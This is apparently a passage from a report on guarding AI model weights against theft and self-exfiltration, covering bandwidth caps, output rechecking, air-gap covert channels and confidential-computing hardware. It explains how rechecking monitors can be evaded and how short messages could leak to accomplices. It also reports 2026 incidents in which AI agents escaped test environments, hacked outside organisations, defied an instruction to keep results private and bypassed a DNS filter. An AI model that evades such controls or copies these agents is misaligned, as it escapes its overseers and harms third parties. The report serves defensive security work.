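The thirty-twofold compression is slightly beyond the strongest compression for which they report exam scores, so the right-hand column is pessimistic. Comparing the rows is more informative, because adding one image per user per day speeds up the theft about fiftyfold, more than the compression does. This suggests a fairly simple countermeasure, which Brown and colleagues mention, of keeping the machines that produce images and speech physically separate from those that hold the language model's weights, so that the language model's machines have to send out only text.

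The researchers also tested three ways of protecting the weights themselves. In one, they retrained a model to make its weights harder to compress, which made compression 3% to 10% less effective. In the example above, that would lengthen a 12-day theft to about 13 days at most.

Another defence is to keep rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could largely undo this for a single layer with little effort. Undoing it for the whole model at once looked much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

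They think most highly of forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a copy was in use. A watermark takes a tenth of a second to compute, and the one they tested, in a single layer, survived further training without errors. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark would help a company find out which machine had leaked, and perhaps bring a lawsuit. It does much less against self-exfiltration, because someone has to get hold of the stolen copy to read the mark, and by then the weights are already gone.

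### Rechecking the answers

The cap determines R, and a company can separately try to reduce f by checking that outgoing answers are genuine. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to do this for text, which relies on a model's answers being almost repeatable. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second computer should pick nearly the same tokens.

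The company records every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample. If someone has tampered with the serving software to hide data in the answers, some of the tokens will differ from those the model would have produced. Rechecking an answer takes several times less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

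Even when nobody has tampered with an output, rerunning the model may not reproduce it exactly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, and when two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question with the same seed 1,000 times and found that the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they examined. For a Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%. A thief can hide data in those near-ties, and busier services have more of them.

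Rinberg and colleagues sort each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous according to how well the rerun explains it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, they calculate that a thief who avoids detection can use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what any hidden code could carry, which is better evidence than a test against a few particular codes. It does not measure how often thefts are caught.

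The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below one in 100, while its list of contributions gives one in 10,000. The lower figure is per token, so a service that checked a trillion tokens a day would still wrongly flag 100 million of them. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm.

That decision is hard. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the obvious rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. On all four models they tested, the rule flagged nearly every honest stream of answers within 250 responses. It also completely missed one kind of attack, in which the thief doesn't know the random numbers and so makes clumsy substitutions.

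The paper's own monitor adds up weak evidence over many responses. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the traffic and equipment stay as they were during calibration. It caught every stream of the clumsy attack, typically within 6 to 14 responses. A thief who knew the random numbers did better. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor caught none of these thefts within 250 responses, even when the thief sent 0.03 bits per token. That is about a thousandth of a token's size, so f is small but not zero. Keeping the random numbers on a separate machine that the thief can't reach would help a great deal.

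Several assumptions behind rechecking are hard to meet if the adversary is a highly capable model. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server is honest, that the records are complete, and that the thief can neither predict which answers will be rechecked nor choose the random numbers. They also assume that the thief can't use side channels such as message timing and power draw. A thief who can slightly delay answers can use the delays to send data without changing the text.

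The scheme detects tampering with the serving software, but a footnote in the paper gives the most important exception for self-exfiltration, which is that the scheme doesn't protect against a model that gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If the model chose words with a hidden meaning, the trusted copy would choose the same words, and the output would pass the check. A short message to an accomplice would therefore get through. To leak its weights this way, the model would first need a program to feed it the file, and that should appear in the records.

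### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic began using a version of the cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which limit the flow of data out of the computing environments where the weights are. (AI Safety Level 3 is a step on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.) The controls were among more than 100 new security measures. Most of the others followed established practice at security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic calls the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

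The controls can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It had not reached that goal as of May 2025. Anthropic did not say what its limit was, so outsiders cannot put it into the formula.

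To limit outgoing data, a company has to know what data is going out and why. Anthropic found early on that working this out improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks in general. It also thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and saw the bandwidth controls as preparation.

The controls were part of a security standard that excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders. A model with a state's hacking skills and an insider's access would fall outside its scope on both counts. Work on the problem has continued, and Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both studies of rechecking, the later of which came out in October 2026.

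### Where a cap stops helping

A cap works best for a cluster that serves a few hundred researchers, and much worse for a public service. A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day at 4 bytes each sends 4 TB a day, twice the size of the example model's weights. If f = 1, a cap that allows this much traffic also allows the weights to leave in half a day, or in 45 minutes if they are compressed sixteenfold.

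The time a theft takes then depends on f. If rechecking holds the thief to 0.5% of the traffic, the theft takes 100 days uncompressed and about six days compressed, so compression undoes most of the benefit of rechecking. But the thief also has to receive the answers. If the thief's accounts get only 0.2% of them, as in the scenario of Brown and colleagues, even the compressed theft would take more than eight years. For a public service, checking who the customers are may therefore protect the weights as much as any limit on bandwidth.

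Four bytes per token is also optimistic. Chat services usually send each token as soon as it is ready, and each one travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). A trillion tokens a day would then come to about 200 TB. A cap that allowed for the packaging would be about fifty times looser than one on the text alone. It would be sensible to apply the cap to the bare text and have a machine on the far side of the cap add the packaging.

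Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway designed to let rival countries check each other's data centres, but much of it would also be useful here. It would overwrite the free fields in each message's addressing information with random values and even out the timing, so that neither could carry hidden data. This would close some of the side channels that Rinberg and colleagues exclude by assumption. The gateway is only a design so far, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

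A cap set for a company's best model also gives little protection to the smaller, cheaper versions that companies often offer. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 GB, which would pass through a 1 Mbit/s link in under six days, or about eight hours with sixteenfold compression. The cap doesn't protect passwords or encryption keys, because a 256-bit key would pass through the same link in about a quarter of a millisecond. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who had copied an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere less well guarded would need to get only the key out.

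The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. Rinberg and colleagues imagine 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could finish before anyone reacted. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had its own 1 Mbit/s link, a thief who controlled them all could finish the 185-day theft in 19 days. Developers' tools and backup systems are also exits if they can reach the weights.

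Disks are the most obvious way around a cap, and the SL5 draft relies on encrypted disks for large transfers. A courier who carries out one 2 TB disk a day moves data as fast as a 185 Mbit/s link. If a company trained one model at several sites by exchanging disks every day, it would routinely send out amounts of data comparable in size to the weights. The cap would still block theft over the network, but the safety of the weights would depend just as much on the encryption and on who handles the disks.

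### Imitation through the answers

A cap on outbound data does nothing to stop distillation, which means training an imitation of the model on the answers the cap lets through. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 GB and would pass through a 1 Mbit/s link in nine hours. Nobody would need to disguise them, because the link exists to carry answers.

Training a model on another model's answers produces an imitation, not a copy. Brown and colleagues say that models made this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. The answers reveal little about the weights directly, although the researchers cite earlier work that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface. Rinberg and colleagues worry more about large-scale access, which they think could let someone gradually reproduce most of a model's behaviour. Both could be right, since an imitation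 can be clearly worse than the original and still be commercially damaging.

Rinberg and colleagues write that countering distillation requires "an entirely different set of defenses". They suggest limiting how many questions each customer can ask, how varied the sampled answers can be, and how much the service reveals about the probabilities behind its answers. These limits make imitation slower and more expensive, but a company can't withhold the answers themselves from paying customers. An isolated network has no such customers. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the things to protect, partly because others could use them for distillation.

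Imitation is probably a smaller worry for self-exfiltration than for espionage. The model would need someone outside to collect its answers and pay for the training, and the result would be a weaker model that might not share its aims. But an imitation might be enough if the model wanted some system with its aims to run beyond its developer's control, rather than its own weights to survive.

### Choosing the limit

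Thiergart and colleagues don't say how high the cap should be, but the formula gives a rough idea. For the theft of a 2 TB model to take at least two years, even if the thief compressed the weights sixteenfold and controlled the whole link, the cap could be no higher than about 16,000 bits per second. That would still allow about 43 million tokens a day, or about 57,000 pages. If thieves could really compress the weights 160-fold, the cap would fall to 1,600 bits per second and the daily allowance to 5,700 pages.

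People could work with either limit, especially if the company compressed the text before sending it. Both limits might be too low for the less capable models outside the enclave, which turn the protected model's plans into code. Thousands of them could get through 5,700 pages in minutes, and the company would be under pressure to raise the limit or move more of the work inside the enclave.

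## How information crosses an air gap

A cap on the outbound link limits only what leaves through that link. Information can also get out of an isolated cluster by four kinds of unplanned route. Someone may have forgotten a network connection or set one up wrongly. People carry disks and maintenance equipment in and out. A spy may have tampered with a component. Finally, all computers give off heat, light, sound and radio waves, which a program can use to send a signal. Sending out a model's weights could take anywhere from hours over a forgotten cable to more than 200 million years over the slowest published emission channel.

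Much of the research on emissions comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, divides an attack on an air-gapped network into three steps: getting malicious software in, collecting data, and getting the data out. A model running on the cluster is already inside, so it can skip the first step. RAND considers it easier to communicate across an air gap once malicious software is running on the isolated side, which suggests that estimates based on outside attackers could understate the risk from a model.

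### Forgotten and misconfigured connections

Isolated networks connect to the outside more often than their operators intend. Many classified networks run automatic tests for internet connectivity, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication events happened on such networks about 300 times a year. The figure comes from one person and doesn't show how long the connections lasted or whether any secrets left. But the operators of these networks take isolation seriously and look for leaks, so a company that has never run such tests has little reason to assume that its own network has had no unintended connections.

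A real network connection is the most dangerous of the four routes for the weights because it has the capacity to carry them. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data through an access token that gave permission to more files than intended. The data wasn't behind an air gap, but it was as large as nineteen copies of a 2 TB model, and a single configuration error exposed it.

Attackers can also provoke such a mistake. RAND describes operations that disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to repair it, will connect debugging equipment to a system meant to stay isolated. A hostile model might be well placed to cause such a fault, since it runs on the hardware that would fail. The obvious precaution is to prepare a repair procedure that keeps the system isolated, so that nobody has to improvise one during an outage.

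Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend continuous scans for unregistered devices, such as cameras, Wi-Fi access points and smart speakers, and no Wi-Fi in buildings where people handle the most valuable AI know-how. For a cluster that holds weights, buying machines without wireless hardware would be better than disabling it, because software that can turn a radio off can often turn it back on.

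### Disks and maintenance equipment

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. It reached the isolated network on a USB drive, according to media reports that Guri cites. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the allegation that a mechanic plugged the drive into the control systems, and add that the attackers had first set up several front companies and attacked five vendors. Stuxnet was built for sabotage, so it had to bring instructions in but didn't need to get much data out. It is therefore strong evidence that a state can get a program across an air gap, but weaker evidence that a state can steal terabytes from behind one.

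Guri describes USBCulprit, malware discovered in 2020 that searches an infected computer for documents and hides encrypted copies on a removable drive. The copies leave when somebody takes the drive to another network. In 2008, an earlier program, Agent.btz, spread to classified US military networks on USB drives, and the Department of Defense then banned removable flash drives on government computers.

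The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, all of them probably built by states. RAND, citing ESET's report, notes that many of the programs ran for years before anyone noticed them. Almost half started automatically when somebody inserted the drive, and almost half could receive commands as well as send data. A drive that regularly travels between an isolated computer and a connected one can therefore carry commands in and data out, though slowly.

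RAND says that data typically leaves air-gapped networks on USB drives, and large drives can hold a whole model, so drives are a more serious threat to the weights than radio waves or blinking lights. The person carrying the drive may not know what is on it, or may be mistaken about why the transfer is necessary.

The SL5 draft relies on encrypted disks to move weights between enclaves, which rules out the simplest countermeasure, a complete ban on disks. For the most sensitive transfers of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for two people to be present, for checks on the disk and its contents before and after the move, and for a record of each transfer. They would also screen people leaving secure areas and search their bags and clothing if necessary.

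The same rules would suit weights, but an encrypted disk looks like random data, so an inspector at the door can't tell an approved copy from a stolen one. Somebody has to check the contents before encryption, on a machine that the model doesn't control.

Maintenance equipment is harder to ban, because broken machines need repair. A technician's laptop may have been on the internet that morning, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A company could keep a set of tools permanently inside the isolated area, so that only the occasional new tool would have to cross the boundary, with the same checks as for a disk.

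### Compromised components

Hidden hardware can carry information out of a sealed room without any change to the room's network. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that it contained a listening device that the Soviets could power from outside with radio waves. The Americans didn't find the device until 1952.

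In a newer case, according to press reports from 2015, the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecommunications company, added malicious software and sent them on. The operation eventually gave the agency access to the Syrian mobile network. Both this case and the embassy bug show that states can get altered equipment past a careful buyer. Neither shows a tampered component carrying files out of an air-gapped network, because the Syrian devices were meant for the internet and the embassy bug carried speech.

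Tampering with software takes fewer resources than tampering with hardware, which usually requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers at every level could attempt software tampering. In December 2022 attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and took sensitive data from the computers that installed it. The same component could still run in an isolated cluster, but without a network connection it would need one of the other routes to send the data out.

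A model can't install an implant without human help, but it could perhaps use one that a state had installed, if it found the device or the state told it where to look.

Buyers can reduce the risk by having an outside party verify the hardware supply chain and by using different suppliers for different parts of the operation, so that one compromise doesn't affect everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend tamper sensors on the racks and radio monitoring to find hidden transmitters. If inspections miss a hidden radio, a shielded room still makes it harder for its signal to reach a receiver outside. This may be a better reason to pay for shielding than the weak accidental emissions of ordinary computers, because a purpose-built transmitter can send much more data.

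### Heat, light, sound and radio

A computer gives off heat, noise and radio energy in amounts that depend on what it is doing. A program that controls the workload can vary one of these in a pattern that stands for ones and zeros, and a nearby sensor can pick up the pattern. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information but was not meant to.

Spies used accidental emissions long before anyone built such channels deliberately. In a case RAND cites, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked up its sounds with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The modern channels are mostly laboratory demonstrations in which researchers control both the sender and receiver.

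Two papers from Guri's group, *LED-it-GO* (2017) and *xLED* (2017), collect the speeds researchers had reported by then. The ultrasound figure below comes from *AiR-ViBeR* (2020), which describes a 2013 experiment with two laptops. The last two columns give the formula's exfiltration times for a 256-bit encryption key and a 2 TB model, assuming the channel runs continuously at its top speed.

| Channel | Top speed | Distance | Time for a key | Time for the weights |
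|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 228 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | About 15 m | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
| Hard-disk noise | 10,000 bits per hour | About 15 m | 92 seconds | 183,000 years |
| Ultrasound | 20 bits per second | 19 m | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |
| Keyboard lights | 150 bits per second | Line of sight | 1.7 seconds | 3,400 years |
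| Router lights (each) | 1,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.26 seconds | 507 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.06 seconds | 127 years |
| Radio waves from a USB connection | 4,800 bits per second | 5–10 m | 0.05 seconds | 106 years |

At 1,000 bits per second, leaking the weights would take about 500 years, and leaking the key about a quarter of a second. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it impractical. Both reports treat keys and passwords as the more likely target. Protecting the weights therefore also depends on where the company stores the key.

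The margin for the weights is large, but smaller than the 500-year figure suggests. Sixteenfold compression would cut the fastest entry in the table from 106 years to less than seven, and the untested 160-fold compression would cut it to about eight months. The figures are also old, and some of the many channels published since 2017 may be faster. Carrying 2 TB in a year without compression would require about 500,000 bits per second, roughly a hundred times the highest speed in the table.

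Many slow channels could also run at once. The figure for router lights is per light, so a thousand of them at full speed would match a 1 Mbit/s link and carry the weights in 185 days. A large data centre has many thousands of lights. The thief would need a sensor that could see all the lights and tell them apart, which is difficult in a room without windows or cameras.

Short messages are a more realistic worry. A thousand characters of plain text is 8,000 bits, which would take eight seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second. A model could use such a message to tell an accomplice where to find a backup, or to ask for help.

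Getting instructions into an isolated network is harder than getting data out. *BitWhisper* (2015) says that the earlier emission channels it discusses could only send data out. Its own channel uses heat to send data in both directions between two adjacent computers, but at 8 bits an hour those thousand characters would take six weeks. Guri lists a later method that sends data both ways using the infrared lights of security cameras. An accomplice would probably still find it easier to send instructions in through imported web text.

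### Blocking emissions

Most of these channels have a short range, so distance is a good defence against them. A thermal channel that reaches 40 cm is useless if the nearest connected computer is in another building. Security engineers use the term red-black separation for keeping equipment that handles secrets physically apart from equipment that doesn't. Many of the demonstrations use a smartphone as the receiver, so the SL5 draft's ban on phones in the protected rooms also removes a likely receiver.

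Metal shielding around a room, known as a Faraday cage, blocks radio waves but can let magnetic fields through. Guri describes two channels that use magnetic fields from a processor to get data out of a shielded computer, although the receiver has to be close by. Shielding and an empty zone around the room therefore work better together than either does alone.

Power lines need separate treatment because they pass through the shield. Researchers have shown that a program can send signals along a computer's power lines, where somebody outside the room could read them. Filters where the lines enter the room can remove signals made of rapid fluctuations. Slow changes in total power use are harder to hide, because the building must still draw the electricity it uses, but they carry less information.

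Removing loudspeakers stops the simplest acoustic channels. Researchers have got around this by using fans, disk drives and power supplies to make sound, so a sensitive room also needs soundproofing and some vibration damping. In a data hall, the noise of thousands of other fans would presumably make any one signal hard to pick out. Indicator lights are easier to deal with, because the operator can cover or remove them.

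Guri is less optimistic about detection. Sensors that look for suspicious signals raise many false alarms because ordinary equipment gives off similar signals. Programs that watch for suspicious behaviour have a more basic weakness, because malicious software with enough privileges can disable or bypass them. This is a good reason to prefer walls, filters and distance when the adversary is a model with strong hacking skills.

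These measures also suit a data centre better than an office. Guri warns that removing functions from ordinary computers is impractical on a wide scale, because people want their computers to play sound. Accelerators don't need to play sound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for noise generators, radio monitoring and shielding at the top two of their five security levels.

AI companies may have trouble getting the best equipment. In his essay on SL5, Nevo urges the US government to help manufacturers build emission control and tamper protection into standard hardware, and notes that the government has been unwilling to share some of its anti-tamper technology.

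### Which attackers can cross

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* includes experts' estimates of how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with a given method in a single operation. The classes run from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), with criminal groups and insiders in the middle.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
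| Exploiting a configuration error | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Planting a malicious portable device | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using emissions and other side channels | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Gaining digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

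The last row is the most relevant because it assumes an air gap. The first three assume an average technology company with basic security, so the chances against a well-run isolated cluster should be lower. Success also means only that the attacker makes useful progress towards the weights, not that the whole theft works. The experts disagreed a good deal about side channels in particular.

On these estimates, an air gap is a serious obstacle for everyone except the strongest states, which would probably get across. A model is hard to place in the table because it needs human help with anything physical but doesn't have to break in.

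### The containment failures of 2026

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show what AI models can do when a boundary is weaker than an air gap. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by two OpenAI models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models were taking a test of hacking ability without their usual safeguards. They escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into a database that held the test answers.

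The evaluation organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that the isolation between models had also failed. About 1,200 agents (running copies of a model that can take actions) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, which differs somewhat from Transformer's account that they were looking for the answers.

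The attack reached another company over the internet, so the test environment must have had some path to the internet. The accounts describe a break-in, not a theft of OpenAI's weights, and Transformer discusses a model copying itself to an outside server as a future possibility. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack.

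OpenAI had disclosed a similar case a day before the Hugging Face announcement, at least ten weeks after it happened. An unreleased model told to keep its test results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model and recorded its misbehaviour. An OpenAI safety researcher later said that the company had improved the safeguards and put the model back into internal use.

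At Anthropic, the boundary failed because people had misconfigured security tests. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during those tests, which went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The models evidently had a working connection to the outside, but the report describes attacks on other organisations, not the removal of weights. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

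On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a DNS filter on a live connection and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). DNS turns a website's name into a numerical address, and a filter can refuse to look up unapproved sites. Here too, the reported breach did not involve a transfer of weights. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

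A network path existed in each of these incidents, so none is evidence that a model crossed a true air gap. They are, however, good evidence against relying on software restrictions alone. Without a physical connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, the three organisations or the chatbot by the routes they used. An outbound rate cap would have hindered them much less, because commands and questions are short enough to pass through even a very slow link.

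They provide little evidence about how well an air gap would hold, though, because the models had easier ways out and so had no reason to try disks or emissions. People also have to set up physical separation correctly, and if they misconfigure a test in haste, they could also leave a cable plugged in. Checking that no cable is connected is at least easier than checking a long list of filter rules.

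Physical separation would also change how companies train agents to browse websites and use online services, because an agent in an isolated cluster would have to learn on stored copies or simulations. A company could isolate only its strongest models, but those are the ones it most wants to train on realistic work.

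## Encrypting the weights in hardware

Someone may still get the weights past the air gap and the cap, for example on a disk that a courier was supposed to deliver to another enclave. If the company encrypted the disk, the thief has a few terabytes of what looks like random data and still needs the key. The company then has to guard a short key instead of terabytes of weights. Many of the channels that can't carry the weights could leak a key in seconds, though, so the safest place for the key is inside a chip that uses it but never outputs it.

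### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit across a network. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection ends when a model processes a request, because the data then sits in memory in readable form. The weights are exposed in the same way, because chips can't yet do a large model's arithmetic on encrypted numbers at a useful speed and have to decrypt the weights first. A readable copy of the weights therefore stays in memory for as long as the model is running.

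Confidential computing aims to protect that copy. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and keeps every other program out of it, including the operating system and the hypervisor. It also encrypts whatever the protected area writes to main memory. In data centres the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

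A company needs confidential computing as well as the older kinds of encryption. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, a framework from the European standards body ETSI lists the two separately, with encryption for models in storage or transfer and confidential computing for models in use.

Most of the commercial interest in hardware encryption comes from customers who don't want a cloud provider to read their data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses confidential computing so that neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers send to its models. A paper on confidential inference from Anthropic treats protecting the model separately from protecting the user's data. Preventing self-exfiltration requires protecting the model, but much of the existing equipment and documentation is designed around theft by a customer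 or a cloud operator.

### How a chip obtains the key

The encrypted weights are stored on a disk, and a separate key server holds the key. The server releases the key only after receiving evidence that the requesting machine is genuine and runs approved software.

Collecting that evidence begins with secure boot, when the chip starts up. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains how this works. The manufacturer signs the chip's firmware (the built-in software that starts it and controls its basic functions) with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which is stored in read-only memory, and rejects the firmware if the check fails.

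The chip then measures its software as it starts up. Each stage computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and records the hash in protected storage before handing over control. No earlier stage measures the first one, so users have to trust it. Ruiloba Portilla recommends keeping it as small and simple as possible.

The next step is attestation. The key server sends the chip a random number that it will accept only once. The chip puts this number and the fingerprints into a statement and signs it with its own private key. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement from when the machine was still in order. On NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, the signature depends on a unique identity that the manufacturer burns into the silicon (dotmagazine, 2026).

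The key server checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the chip's certificate and that the fingerprints are on the company's approved list. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* stresses that a machine must prove it runs the approved software on approved hardware under the approved policy before it gets the key. If anything fails to match, the server does not release the key.

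If everything matches, the server encrypts the key so that only the protected area that produced the evidence can decrypt it. Anyone who intercepts the encrypted key can't use it. The protected area decrypts the key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

With current NVIDIA equipment, a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary processor uses the GPU, so both chips need attestation. *PAL*M* (2026), a study of how to prove facts about large AI models, assumes that an attacker may control the software that starts the virtual machine and assigns it a GPU. The virtual machine therefore has to obtain and check the GPU's attestation before it trusts the GPU with anything.

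This arrangement also determines where the weights first become readable. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for operators to keep model files encrypted whenever they are outside the confidential virtual machine, so the files can be readable inside it. They then travel to the GPU over another encrypted link. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, only the accelerator decrypts the weights, so a break-in on the ordinary processor would expose much less.

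### The Weight Custody Manifest

A recent example of key release is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that customers increasingly want to run valuable models on computers they control, and that once the weights are there, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract. Under the standard, the developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. The developer can also withdraw access later.

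Withdrawing access to the key is probably a weaker defence than it sounds. The broker can refuse the next request, but a machine that already has the key keeps it until something makes the machine restart or erase the key. To guard against a model trying to escape, a company would want the key to expire quickly, so that every running copy had to request it again.

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. It also says that two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let anyone check that the program they downloaded matches the published source code, but they don't show that the code is secure.

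The public can repeat much less than this. All 91 checks in OPAQUE's four-level test suite pass, but Help Net Security points out that they test the logic of the exchange against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. A pass therefore shows that the exchange logic works as designed. A developer has to run a separate test on a particular machine to find out whether it would protect real weights.

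The standard also has a limit that no test suite could remove. An attacker who has extracted the signing key from the chip can produce valid signatures that are indistinguishable from the chip's own. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the published research on physical attacks.

An isolated cluster has an advantage here over a customer's data centre. A broker that serves customers has to accept requests from machines outside the developer's network, so a thief with a forged attestation could request a key from almost anywhere. An isolated cluster's key server only accepts requests from machines inside the cluster, so a thief would first have to get a forged request across the air gap.

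### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host, the ordinary computer that sends it work. Today's products fall some way short of that. The comparison below draws on their account of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, dotmagazine's description of the H100, and Jain, Go and Mahajan's study of how thieves could take weights from GPUs (*CloakLM*, 2026).

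| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Current NVIDIA hardware |
|---|---|
| The accelerator has its own built-in identity and a key store that the host can't access | The GPU signs attestations with an identity burned into the chip |
| The accelerator closes its memory to the host, and the host can't override it | Blackwell isolates memory, but relies on the ordinary processor's protected area to do so |
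| Hardware encrypts all links between accelerators | GPUs in the same protected group encrypt and authenticate their links |
| Tamper protection covers every place where the data is readable | GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks |
| The accelerator runs only signed code, including each small operation | Blackwell's code verification relies on the ordinary processor's protected area |
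| Approved operations can't leak data in combination | No mechanism |

The reliance on the ordinary processor is probably the most important gap. The GPU's protection depends on Intel's or AMD's security as well as NVIDIA's, and researchers have broken both Intel's and AMD's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's system, says that the system inherits the threat assumptions of the processor technologies it relies on, and that the combination gives attackers more targets.

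The accelerator also has to close its memory to the host at the right time. Thiergart and colleagues specify that it must block the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting outgoing data before it restores access. Otherwise, every transfer would briefly expose the weights, even if the encryption were perfect.

Jain and colleagues explain that confidential computing controls which programs may read GPU memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because the GPU reads the weights for every token and encryption would slow down each read too much. Someone who bypassed the access control by probing the hardware could therefore read the weights. This memory usually sits in the same package as the GPU, so probing it should be much harder than fitting a device to a removable memory module. Thiergart and colleagues still ask for protection, and suggest that an accelerator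 could erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering.

The manufacturer has to include these features before it sends the chip's design to the factory, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to request them while the chip is still being designed. They want buyers to test a sample of each delivery, for example by checking that the host can't read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests would catch a feature that didn't work, but probably not a backdoor hidden during manufacture. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

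### What it costs in speed

Jain and colleagues put the extra delay from confidential computing at about 10% to 20%, a figure they took from earlier work. A ten-second answer would then take 11 to 12 seconds. If each chip produced proportionally fewer answers per hour, a company would need 10% to 20% more chips to serve the same users.

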